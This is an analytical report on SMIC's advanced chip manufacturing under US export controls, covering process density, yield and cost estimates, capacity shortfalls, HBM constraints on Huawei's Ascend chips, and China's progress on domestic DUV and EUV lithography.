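In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner published measurements comparing the Kirin 9030 with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that uses some EUV. The N+2 column below is derived from the reductions they report, and its density is calculated from the cell dimensions.

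| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between gates | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Height of a standard circuit cell | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Pitch of the finest wires | 40nm | 32.5nm | About 40nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | About 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

SMIC's N+3 process has a transistor density about 5% higher than TSMC's N6. SMIC achieved this partly through layout, for example by placing electrical contacts directly over the active part of the transistor, which N6 does not do. It also had to use quadruple patterning for its finest wires, where double patterning is enough for N6. By the same measure, N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A process, even though its finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest processors.

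In 2023, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that SMIC's N+3 would be a true 5nm process with over 130 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC delivered N+3 in the period they forecast, but its density was at least 13% lower than predicted.

The efficiency gap is much wider than the density gap. Apple's small, low-power core is 20% faster than the Kirin 9030's main core on integer calculations and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5, so it is about 5.4 times as efficient. Two of Huawei's three core types also failed to hold their rated top speeds, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to limits on heat, power or stability.

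These results reflect more than SMIC's manufacturing. Huawei's core designs are several years behind Apple's, and Apple uses much newer TSMC processes than N6. Small, slow cores are also naturally more efficient than large, fast ones. The main core of Apple's 2020 M1, which TSMC made at 5nm, is a fairer comparison. It is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power, but much of that advantage comes from doing more work per clock cycle, which depends heavily on the design.

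The best test would be to compare the same core design on two processes. Patel and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small Arm core and found that the version made on SMIC's N+2 process roughly matched the one made on Samsung's 4nm-class process in speed and power. They thought Samsung's manufacturing problems were part of the reason. The result still suggests that outside observers could easily attribute too much of Huawei's efficiency gap to SMIC's process.

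Huawei's Kirin 9030, made on SMIC's N+3 process, is almost the same size as the Kirin 9020, made on N+2, so the new process did not increase the number of processors per wafer. Huawei used the extra transistor density for another processor core, more graphics units and larger memory caches. If N+3 needs more machine time per wafer or has a lower yield than N+2, each Kirin 9030 takes up more of SMIC's capacity than a Kirin 9020 did.

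Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali on government orders. That could spare Huali some of the years of trial and error SMIC went through as it builds its planned 7nm line, though Huali would still need the chipmaking machines.

### How SMIC's pace compares with its rivals'

SMIC took about as long as Samsung to get from 14nm to 7nm, and less time than Intel. The table uses Grunewald and Phenicie's dates for volume production at 7nm or its equivalent.

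| Manufacturer | 16/14nm | 7nm-class | Next full generation | Years from 16/14nm to 7nm | Years from 7nm to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 (5nm) | 3 | 2 |
| Samsung | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 (5nm) | 4 | 1 |
| Intel | 2014 | 2021 | 2023 (Intel 4) | 7 | 2 |
| SMIC | 2019 | 2023 (N+2) | None by mid-2026 | 4 | About 3 so far |

Counting N+1 as SMIC's 7nm process would shorten its first step to two or three years and lengthen the second to four or five. One might have expected SMIC to move faster than the companies that went first, because it knew the process could work and had hired engineers from TSMC.

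Multiple patterning can be hard even without export controls. Intel could buy any machine it wanted, but its 10nm process, later renamed Intel 7, relied on quadruple patterning instead of EUV and ran years late.

The clearer slowdown came after 7nm. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all used EUV for their next full generation. SMIC spent more than two years on N+3, which is only about 22% denser than N+2. This pattern fits the EUV ban well, since lacking EUV matters more as the lines get finer, but it also fits the other equipment controls, and we can't separate their effects from the dates alone.

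### Yield, cost and cycle time

SMIC does not publish its yields, and a phone teardown can only examine chips that worked. Estimates vary widely, and most rest on unnamed sources or indirect evidence.

| Date | Process | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | N+2 | 10% | Commentators whom Patel and colleagues dispute |
| September 2023 | N+2 | 0.14 flaws per square centimetre, or about 86% for the Kirin 9000S | Hearsay from China, reported by Patel and colleagues |
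| September 2023 | N+2 | "Satisfactory" | DIGITIMES, apparently inferred from the phone launch |
| 2024 | Planned 5nm process | Low | Reports covered by Asia Times |
| September 2025 | SMIC's 7nm-class production | Poor | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | N+3 | Yield problems, no figure | TechInsights, in Tom's Hardware |
| April 2026 | 5nm process | As low as 20% | Estimates cited by the American Enterprise Institute |

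Patel and colleagues supported their high figure with microscope images of the Kirin 9000S, which showed fairly clean, uniform transistors, and with Chinese users' reports of little variation between phones. Both are reasonable signs of a well-controlled process, but the flaw density counts only outright defects. They acknowledged that they didn't know how many chips worked but were too slow or used too much power.

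Huawei's sales plans make the 10% yield estimate hard to believe. CSIS reported in 2023 that the company expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new processor that year. At a 10% yield, SMIC would have needed about 335,000 wafers to supply them. Its last published FinFET capacity was 15,000 wafers a month, or 180,000 a year. Even if SMIC had used all of that capacity for this chip, it would have needed a yield of at least 19%. At 86%, it would have needed about 39,000 wafers. The calculation assumes that Huawei met its target and that SMIC had added little capacity since 2020, so it is better evidence against very low yields than for high ones.

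The estimates of 86% and 20% could both be right, because they refer to different processes and perhaps to chips of different sizes.

Low yield probably adds more to SMIC's costs than the extra exposures do. Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55–60%. Lithography is about 30% of the processing cost, so each wafer would cost nearly 20% more. Suppose TSMC's yield is 80%. If SMIC's were 50%, each working chip would cost about 1.9 times as much as TSMC's. If it were 20%, each would cost almost five times as much. That may be why the engineers in the Asia Times article expected SMIC's 5nm chips to cost several times as much as chips made with EUV.

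If the 20% yield is right, the American Enterprise Institute's 40–50% cost premium for SMIC's 5nm process must be per wafer. A premium of that size per working chip would imply a yield of about 66% on the same assumptions.

Cycle time, the time a wafer takes to get through the factory, is even less certain. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* (TechInsights, 2023), Dick James wrote that immersion lithography lengthens cycle times and probably lowers yields, but he gave no figures. Longer cycles delay improvements in yield because engineers have to wait for a wafer to finish before they can see whether a process change has worked, so they can run fewer experiments each year. Longer cycles don't reduce monthly output by themselves, since a factory can have more wafers in progress at once.

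TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* gives subscribers a reconstruction of the full set of lithography masks used in N+3. Each exposure normally has its own mask, so counting the masks could replace the assumed 60 or 100 passes in the capacity formula with a measured figure, though it would not reveal the yield.

### Failure of the controls, or proof that they work?

Chinese state media treated the Mate 60 Pro as proof that American sanctions had failed, and Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, disagreed, saying that "the export controls are working because that chip is not nearly as good" as American ones (Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*).

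Whether the controls have worked depends on the standard used, as with the aims that McGuire and Sullivan described. CSIS thinks the 2022 controls were meant to push China's chipmaking back to a level before 14nm, which they had not done by August 2023. Raimondo judged them by the American lead instead. CSIS also argued that Chinese progress can show that controls have missed some of their aims without showing that they are useless.

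The Mate 60 Pro is weak evidence for either view of the 2022 controls because much of the work on N+2 came before them. N+3 is a better test because it reached the market three years after the controls. It shows that SMIC could still improve its process, but the gain in density was modest and required more complex patterning.

The lack of EUV machines can't by itself explain why SMIC has less than half of the 7nm capacity that TSMC built without them. TSMC brought its first 7nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month with the same family of immersion scanners that SMIC uses. Even the high estimate for SMIC at the end of 2025 was 45,000. The EUV ban makes each of SMIC's wafers harder to produce, but TSMC also had unrestricted access to American etching, deposition and inspection machines and the engineers who maintain them. The controls on that equipment are a more likely cause of the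 gap, along with any factors unrelated to export rules.

The EUV ban should matter more for SMIC's next process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that, without EUV, a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5nm process from 2020. SMIC would probably need quadruple patterning for a second wiring layer, and for a third unless it gave up some design flexibility. Each of those layers would take more etching and deposition, so SMIC would need more machines to process the same number of wafers.

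## Other causes of slow growth

SMIC might have struggled to expand its advanced production even without export controls. Chinese designers could buy better chips from TSMC, the chip industry slumped in 2022 and 2023, and some state-backed Chinese projects wasted large sums. The technology is also so difficult that two manufacturers that faced no controls gave up on 7nm, and Intel fell years behind its own schedule. Each of these causes should have slowed SMIC at a particular time and left particular signs, such as idle production lines. SMIC's record suggests that they explain its late start and a pause of about six months from late 2020. They explain less well why advanced capacity stayed scarce after customers began competing for it.

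### Weak demand while TSMC was available

A Chinese designer that can order from TSMC has little reason to choose SMIC for its most advanced chips. In late 2018 Apple and Huawei were the only companies selling phones with 7nm processors, according to CSIS, and TSMC made the processors for both. SMIC began 14nm production a year later. If a lack of customers held SMIC back, it would likely have had idle capacity on its FinFET lines and postponed expansion until they filled up.

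SMIC's FinFET lines were underused from late 2020, after the foundry rule stopped Huawei's orders, but only for about two quarters. When SMIC discussed its first-quarter 2021 results, managers described FinFET demand as very strong, according to the Hong Kong financial news site Finet. In August, Zhao Haijun said that the company's FinFET capacity was in short supply and that customers kept coming (Zheng 2021, *SMIC says its FinFET process is in production*).

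SMIC's sales support executives' claims that demand is strong, though executives have an interest in telling investors this. FinFET and 28nm chips reached a record 18.2% of revenue in the third quarter of 2021, and their sales grew 35% in a single quarter, according to a Chinese broker's note from November 2021.

Yet the capacity Zhao described in August was 15,000 wafers a month, the same as at the end of 2020. SMIC was spending most of its budget on mature chips and had said that more FinFET capacity would need export licences. Its lines were full and customers were waiting, so the lack of growth was probably a supply problem.

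TSMC nevertheless took many orders that might have gone to SMIC. Customers in mainland China provided 8% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to the *Economic Observer*'s *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). That was about $2.6 billion of TSMC's roughly $33 billion total, and more than SMIC's average quarterly revenue that year. Some of that money bought mature chips, or 3nm chips that SMIC couldn't make. The remaining orders might have given SMIC a stronger reason to invest, but they could not have increased its output much while its production lines were already full.

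Huawei's illegal purchases from TSMC took too few orders from SMIC to explain a shortfall of tens of thousands of wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put the purchases at more than 2.9 million Ascend processor chips. Officials told CSIS the number was more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. At 36 working chips per wafer, the figure used earlier for a large AI chip, SMIC would have needed about 80,000 wafers to make 2.9 million chips. That is about 3,400 wafers a month over 2023 and 2024, when the Council on Foreign Relations says TSMC made the chips. Patel and colleagues also describe this as a stopgap while SMIC, hampered by export controls, struggled to start production, so the purchases are better evidence of a shortage at SMIC than of weak demand.

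The United States has since made TSMC harder for Chinese designers to use. Until November 2026, they could have a chip made abroad at 16nm or below without a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging company certified that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Most high-end Chinese phone processors had relied on this route since 2025, according to the Economic Observer. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November closed the route to companies based in mainland China. They now need either an official ruling that the chip isn't controlled or a licence for the order. Some designers already have such rulings and are still using TSMC.

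If a lack of customers were limiting SMIC, its advanced output should now rise quickly as orders return to China. But SMIC used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and Zhao said it had slowed work on its own engineering and research wafers to make room for urgent orders. Moving a chip to SMIC also takes months, because each foundry has its own design rules and the customer has to redo the layout and test the result.

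### The downturn of 2022 and 2023

A slump in chip sales should reduce a foundry's revenue first and its investment soon after. It should affect foundries in every country, and the effect should fade once demand recovers. SMIC's revenue fits this pattern. It fell sharply from the last quarter of 2022, after the company told shareholders in March that demand was easing in some markets.

Zhao had been more confident in February 2022, when he said that strong demand for Chinese-made chips would let SMIC "dodge the risks" of oversupply, and that its capacity could not meet even 10% of its customers' demand (Tech Wire Asia (2022)). Revenue fell soon afterwards, which is a reason to treat executives' remarks about demand with caution, including those about FinFET wafers in 2021.

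The slump is a poor explanation for slow growth in advanced capacity. It made machines easier to get, because toolmakers had fewer orders elsewhere and caught up on Chinese ones. SMIC also brought its N+2 process to volume production that year. Weak phone sales may have delayed some of SMIC's advanced lines by a few quarters, but advanced capacity was still scarce at the end of 2025, long after the slump had ended.

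### Failed projects and corruption

By August 2019, 16 months before the SMIC listing, decades of industrial planning had not enabled China to make advanced chips. In *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, VerWey (2019), an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, attributed this mainly to badly allocated money and a lack of skilled people. Provincial and city funds had raised an estimated $80 billion since 2014, but they duplicated each other's projects and exaggerated the value of their investments. Much of the money went to state-owned companies that faced little real competition. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had instead concentrated on one or two products, such as memory chips or foundry services.

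VerWey predicted that China's plans would fall short of their goals. The paper mentions US export controls as a further challenge, but it appeared before most of the equipment rules, so it is good evidence that China would have missed its most ambitious targets anyway.

The clearest failure in advanced logic was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC). Founded in 2017, it planned to make 14nm and then 7nm chips, but it ran out of money in 2020, before the SMIC listing, and never reached volume production. Any estimate of what China would have built without the controls should leave out HSMC's planned capacity.

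Two other well-known cases are less relevant. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, defaulted on its bonds in late 2020, but its main manufacturing business was YMTC, which makes memory chips. In 2022 Chinese authorities began investigating managers of the Big Fund for corruption. This may have delayed some new investment, but SMIC had plenty of cash and didn't depend on the fund for every machine it bought.

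If waste and corruption were the main cause, they should have slowed other kinds of chipmaking too. But China's mature-node capacity grew quickly under the same government, and CXMT and YMTC became large memory makers. Waste could still have harmed advanced logic more, because a bad investment loses more money when each factory costs $10 billion or more. Even so, waste doesn't explain why SMIC expanded slowly when it had money, customers and a working 7nm process.

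### Shortages of skilled staff

A company with too few experienced engineers should take longer to develop each process and get poor yields from it, especially at the finest nodes, but improve gradually as its staff learn. SMIC's record partly fits this pattern. CSIS thought SMIC's inexperience with its machines was holding back complex 7nm chips in 2021, and most reports since 2025 describe its yields on advanced chips as poor.

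Taiwan's experience shows how much trained people can matter. VerWey notes that 19,000 US-trained technicians returned there between 1980 and 1988, and that Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987, had been an executive at Texas Instruments. SMIC has hired from TSMC, but it has also lost people, including Wu Jingang in 2021. He was a research vice-president and one of its five core technical staff, and had worked on FinFET development. Zheng reports that the company said his departure did not seriously harm its research, and its N+2 process reached volume production two years later.

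Staff shortages explain SMIC's yields better than they explain its wafer capacity. Inexperienced engineers can ruin wafers on a finished line, but CSIS's sources and SMIC both described lines left unfinished because machines were missing.

Since October 2022, the controls have caused part of the staff shortage by driving American engineers out of advanced Chinese factories. Counting the whole shortage as an independent cause would therefore understate the effect of the controls.

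### How other companies fared at 7nm

Six companies had reached 16/14nm by the end of 2019. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC went on to 7nm. The other two, GlobalFoundries of the United States and UMC of Taiwan, stopped trying to reach it.

GlobalFoundries had 7nm test chips running at its Fab 8 and expected to begin trial production in early 2018, according to *Globalfoundries unveils plan for 7nm FinFET manufacturing*. In August 2018, the company announced that it was putting the 7nm programme "on hold indefinitely", cutting jobs and moving its researchers to 14nm and 12nm (GlobalFoundries, 2018). The processor designer AMD turned to TSMC for its 7nm chips. GlobalFoundries' withdrawal left TSMC and Samsung as the only foundries offering the node (McLellan, 2018, *And Then There Were Three*).

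UMC made a similar choice at about the same time. It decided to keep improving its 14nm and 12nm processes but to suspend research on anything finer than 12nm, according to an interview with its co-presidents in DIGITIMES. Its new 14nm process brought in only 2% of sales in the last quarter of 2017, and it planned to cut investment by about a quarter in 2018, to $1.1 billion (Patterson, 2018, *UMC Slashes Capex*).

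These two companies are weaker evidence of technical difficulty than Intel is, because they stopped mainly for commercial reasons. Each would have had to spend billions of dollars to compete with TSMC for a limited number of customers. SMIC had state funding and, after 2020, a large customer, Huawei, that could not legally go elsewhere.

Without the US rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC, SMIC might have responded to the same market by staying at 14nm for longer. If so, US policy as a whole may have reduced SMIC's supply of machines while creating much of the demand for its 7nm chips, which would complicate estimates of the policy's effect.

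Intel's long delay at 10nm, its equivalent of 7nm, is evidence that the technology was hard, because Intel had unrestricted access to chipmaking equipment. SMIC's four-year step from 14nm to 7nm is therefore not unusual and can be explained without export controls.

Technical difficulty explains the slow growth after 2023 less well than it explains the slow growth before. Difficulty should mainly delay the start of production, because once a process works, a company can expand by ordering more of the same machines, as TSMC did at 7nm. SMIC had N+2 in volume production in 2023, but two years later even the high estimate of its 7nm capacity was less than half of what TSMC had built at that node. Poor yields may have made expansion less attractive, since each wafer produced fewer chips to sell, but the state was willing to subsidise that cost.

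### The worldwide queue for equipment

More recently, long waits for equipment have slowed chipmakers everywhere. In November 2026 Zhao said that so many companies were expanding at once that popular machines took 16 to 24 months to arrive, and the scarcest took longer. SMIC's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter because some deliveries were delayed, according to the Economic Observer. Zhao expected wafers to remain very scarce in 2027.

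This queue would have slowed SMIC in 2026 even if every government had let it buy freely. It also makes SMIC's recent statements that it is waiting for supporting equipment harder to interpret, because the delay may come partly from export rules and partly from ordinary manufacturing backlogs. But the queue can't explain the shortage of supporting machines that CSIS's sources described in December 2024, when toolmakers were selling record amounts of equipment to China.

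### Memory or logic wafers?

Analysts disagree about what currently limits China's AI chip production. Patel and colleagues (2025) and Epoch AI (2026) argued that Huawei has a worse shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than of logic wafers. But in July 2026, Liang and Li described in DIGITIMES how 15 chip designers were competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity. Both accounts can be right because they cover different products.

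HBM is itself under export control. The United States announced the restriction on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. China obtained about 13 million foreign stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Once those ran out, Huawei would depend mainly on CXMT, which Patel and colleagues expected to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 chips.

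Patel and colleagues also point out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory and didn't ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. They take this as a sign that memory was the real shortage. Another possible explanation is that Chinese negotiators asked for what they thought they could get.

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about five times what Patel and colleagues forecast:

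| Ascend model | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably similar to that in phones | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These chips don't need many wafers. Each Ascend 950 has two processor chips of about 400 square millimetres, while each 910C has two of about 665. If flaws are as common as in the earlier example of a 40% yield on a 600-square-millimetre chip, each wafer would produce about 78 working chips of the smaller size or about 29 of the larger. SMIC could then make the processors for all 1.5 million units with just under 5,000 wafers a month. It would need fewer if Huawei still had some TSMC-made chips for the 910C.

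Phone processors need more wafers than AI chips do. If SMIC made 50 million phone processors a year at 140 square millimetres each, the size of Huawei's recent ones, it would need about 11,500 wafers a month at the same defect density. Huawei's phones and AI chips together would need about 16,000 a month.

If China could process 20,000 wafers a month, the upper limit Nikkei's sources gave in early 2026, only about 4,000 would be left for designers other than Huawei. Fifteen designers would then compete fiercely for that capacity, while Huawei's AI chip production would still depend mostly on memory. If SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month, nearly 29,000 would be left, and the competition would be harder to explain. The DIGITIMES report therefore fits the lower capacity estimates better, although other designers' orders have probably grown too.

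Lin Meibing, an analyst at the research firm ICTIME quoted by the Economic Observer, ranks HBM as the tightest part of the AI chip supply chain, ahead of advanced wafers. But Lin also sees a shortage of wafers, saying that customers have already claimed almost all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027 and that new capacity will arrive only in the second half.

Nobody has published a reliable account of who gets SMIC's wafers. TMTPost's column *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of N+2 capacity at 43% but cites no source. It also says Huawei gets 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month, which is only 21%.

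The biggest uncertainty in the wafer calculation is SMIC's yield on large chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, TSMC may have made most or all of the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs sold so far. If so, SMIC has little experience of making large AI chips in volume. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller processor chips for the 950 to improve the yield. If the yield were half what is assumed here, the AI chips would need nearly 10,000 wafers a month, and Huawei's total would exceed 20,000.

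Logic wafers could become the main limit later if HBM supply grows. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei could also design chips with more computing power per unit of memory, which would take more logic wafers for the same amount of HBM.

The HBM shortage can therefore explain why Huawei makes so few AI chips, but it does not explain SMIC's limited logic capacity well. If a lack of memory were limiting demand for SMIC's wafers, some of its advanced lines would be idle, and chip designers would not be waiting to use them.

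### Three ways to estimate the delay

To estimate how much the controls slowed China, an analyst has to guess what would have happened without them. SMIC's early plans provide a benchmark for the number of wafers. Its earlier rate of progress and the experience of foreign companies can be used to judge how quickly it reached finer nodes.

| Benchmark | What SMIC would have done | Apparent delay | Main biases |
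|---|---|---|---|
| Early plans | Reached 35,000 FinFET wafers a month by about spring 2022 | 1–2 years on the high capacity estimate, almost 4 or more on the low one | Plans are often too optimistic, but this one predates the AI boom |
| Earlier trend | Stayed 3–5 years behind TSMC | 0–5 years at 5nm | Each node is harder than the last, but the trend already includes some effects of controls |
| Foreign companies | Taken 3–7 years from 16/14nm to 7nm and 1–2 more to the next generation | None at 7nm, 0–4 years at 5nm | Leaves out companies that gave up, but the others had no leader to copy |

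The 2022 date assumes that SMIC kept up its 2020 pace, and such plans often fail without outside interference. GlobalFoundries cancelled its 7nm process in the year it had expected to start trial production. Using SMIC's target as the benchmark could therefore overstate the effect of the controls, although the earlier EUV block and the later AI boom bias the estimate toward understating it.

SMIC reached 14nm four or five years after TSMC. It reached 7nm five years after TSMC, or only three if its 7nm process is dated from the chips it had on the market in 2021 (Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*). TSMC reached 5nm in 2020, so a similar lag of three to five years would have given SMIC a 5nm process between 2023 and 2025.

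Whether SMIC missed that date depends on what counts as 5nm. If N+3 counts, SMIC was at most about two years late, since N+3 appeared in late 2025. But N+3 packs transistors much less densely than TSMC's 5nm process. N+4 might match that density, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it in an AI chip due in late 2028. That would make SMIC three to five years late, or less if N+4 appears in a phone first.

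The trend probably overstates how fast SMIC would have progressed without the controls, because late starters usually find each new node harder as they approach the frontier. But the EUV block and the 2020 Entity List designation had already affected SMIC before it reached 7nm in volume, so a trend that includes those years builds some of the harm from the controls into the baseline.

The time SMIC took to move from 14nm to 7nm was within the range of its foreign rivals, so this comparison shows no delay at that step. Its rivals used EUV machines to reach the next generation. On their schedule, SMIC would have followed N+2 with a 5nm process in 2024 or 2025. If N+3 counts as a 5nm process, SMIC was at most about a year late. If only N+4 counts, a 2028 launch would be three or four years late.

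Comparing SMIC only with companies that reached 7nm leaves out GlobalFoundries and UMC, which makes normal progress look faster than it was. The remaining companies were also richer and had worked at the frontier for decades. But they had to discover methods that SMIC could learn from published research, finished chips and experienced staff, so SMIC might reasonably have moved faster than they did. Comparing SMIC's advanced business with its mature-chip business is a poor guide to the length of a delay because the two started from such different sizes.

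Other causes could easily account for the shortest delays in the table. Weak demand left SMIC's FinFET lines underused for about half a year, and the slump in phone sales may have postponed investment for a few more quarters. Together these could explain a one-year delay in reaching 35,000 wafers, but not a delay of almost four years, because SMIC had customers and money for most of that time and had a 7nm process in volume production from 2023.

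## Whether the controls sped up China's own toolmaking

Despite a delay of several years, the controls could still leave China with more advanced capacity than open trade would have, but only if they produced an equipment industry that later expanded that capacity faster than foreign suppliers would have. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% in 2023 to 35% in 2025, and the controls probably caused part of that rise. But most of the new sales seem to be for mature chips, and China's own immersion DUV scanners were still in factory trials in 2026.

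### The toolmakers' home market

Chinese firms supplied 9.6% of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023 by CSIS's count, or about 15% by the research firm Bernstein's estimate. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the latest full-year figure, which is for 2025 and comes from China's semiconductor industry association.

| Year | Chinese share of the home market | Source |
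|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 10% | Industry association, in Tom's Hardware |
| 2023 | 9.6% | CSIS |
| 2023 | 15% | Bernstein, in CSIS |
| 2024 | 25% | CSIS |
| 2025 | 35% | Industry association, in Tom's Hardware |

Part of the 2025 jump in Chinese toolmakers' share of the country's equipment spending came from a fall in foreign purchases. After years of stockpiling, China spent less on equipment in 2025 than the record $49.5 billion it spent in 2024. If total spending fell by 10%, Chinese toolmakers' sales would have grown by about 26%, from $12.4 billion to $15.6 billion, while their share grew by 40%. The share should rise again in 2026, because Beijing now requires new production lines to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

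Chinese firms' market share varied widely by type of machine. In 2025 it was more than 40% in both etching and deposition, 25% in metrology and 18% in lithography. Most of the lithography machines were for older chips or for packaging, the stage in which finished chips are enclosed. The association's figures don't include a share for cleaning machines, but ACM Research, which specializes in them, had sales of $901 million in 2025 and forecast up to $1.18 billion for 2026.

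The 35% share of all equipment doesn't show that China met its 30% target for 2025, though CSIS and Tom's Hardware both report that the share beat it. The target, as CSIS quotes it from the government's 2015 technical roadmap, was for equipment at 20–14nm, and CSIS thinks the recent gains probably came from mature chips.

### What Naura, AMEC and SMEE can supply

Naura, China's largest toolmaker, sells etching and deposition machines and furnaces. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 27.1 billion yuan ($4 billion), more than four times its revenue for all of 2020, though some of that came from equipment for solar cells and batteries. The clearest evidence of what SMIC buys from Naura is for 28nm production, where Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces. AMEC, which specialises in etching, increased its revenue by more than 30% in 2025.

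The market shares and these revenue figures aren't split by node, so they don't show how much Naura or AMEC sells for 14nm or 7nm production. In late 2024 CSIS found that Chinese equipment was still "almost exclusively confined to legacy nodes". Many etching, deposition and cleaning machines can work at both 28nm and 7nm, so a supplier that does well at 28nm could go on to supply the finer nodes. But a machine for an undemanding step at 7nm is much easier to build than one for the finest layers.

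In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, YMTC and a design software company described the Chinese equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". An article by Chinese academics and executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, proposed goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), it called for stable production on a domestic 14nm line and trial operation of an entirely domestic 7nm one. These goals suggest that Chinese firms could not yet equip either line.

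Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the state-backed scanner maker, is much further behind. Its most advanced product is a 90nm-class DUV scanner without immersion. Tom's Hardware says the scanner is in mass production, while Low and colleagues say SMEE has sold none commercially since building the prototype in 2011. Neither account suggests that SMEE can supply a scanner for the critical layers of a 14nm or 7nm chip.

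SMEE said in November 2026 that Chinese firms made more than 90% of the key components in its lithography systems and that it was moving to volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A high share of local parts reduces exposure to sanctions but doesn't indicate how fine a pattern the machine can print. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* recommends caution about Chinese lithography announcements. SMEE's record supports that caution, since one of its shareholders announced a 28nm machine in an online post in December 2023 and then deleted the post.

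### China's immersion DUV machines

In 2025, SMIC began testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with links to Huawei. The Financial Times compared the scanner's design with an ASML model from 2008. By July 2026, a new state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and begun production. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

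Reuters' source called this mass production, but five machines are less than 4% of the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML sells in a year, and the same source said the machines needed further testing. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five, while Reuters reported that they would arrive later in the year. The buyers, reportedly SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, were to use them for validation, running test wafers to find out whether the machines were good enough for production.

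Aishengna's scanner can reportedly print 28nm-class patterns in one exposure and could reach 7nm by multiple patterning. Reaching 7nm would be harder because multiple patterning requires very precise alignment. Aishengna has published neither the scanner's alignment accuracy nor its speed. JP Morgan analysts wrote that a handful of machines is "not the same" as machines fit for high-volume manufacturing.

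The scanners also still depend on foreign parts, including many critical components from Japan. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Yuliangsheng's machine has projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Because Zeiss doesn't acknowledge this supply, it is a weak basis for building 20 machines a year.

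Stanciuc also reports that Huawei is funding the lithography suppliers and helping to get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. This helps because Chinese chipmakers had rarely been willing to risk wafers on an unproven scanner. Huawei's involvement is a fairly direct result of US policy, although the company is responding to the Entity List and the 2020 foundry rule as much as to the equipment controls.

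### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) still described it that way in September 2026. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

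The power of the EUV light source is one measure of how far China still has to go, because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML's production machines have sources of about 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, and a Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt source made mostly from domestic parts (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). A production machine also needs mirrors, a vacuum system and wafer stages of matching quality, and all of them must run for weeks without failing. ASML shipped its first EUV research machines in 2006, 13 years before chipmakers used the technology commercially.

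Forecasts differ partly because they refer to different milestones:

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's target, in Tom's Hardware | – | Chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| Reuters' sources, in Tom's Hardware | – | Chips from the prototype by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, in Low and colleagues | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Machines not yet ready for commercial use by 2030 |
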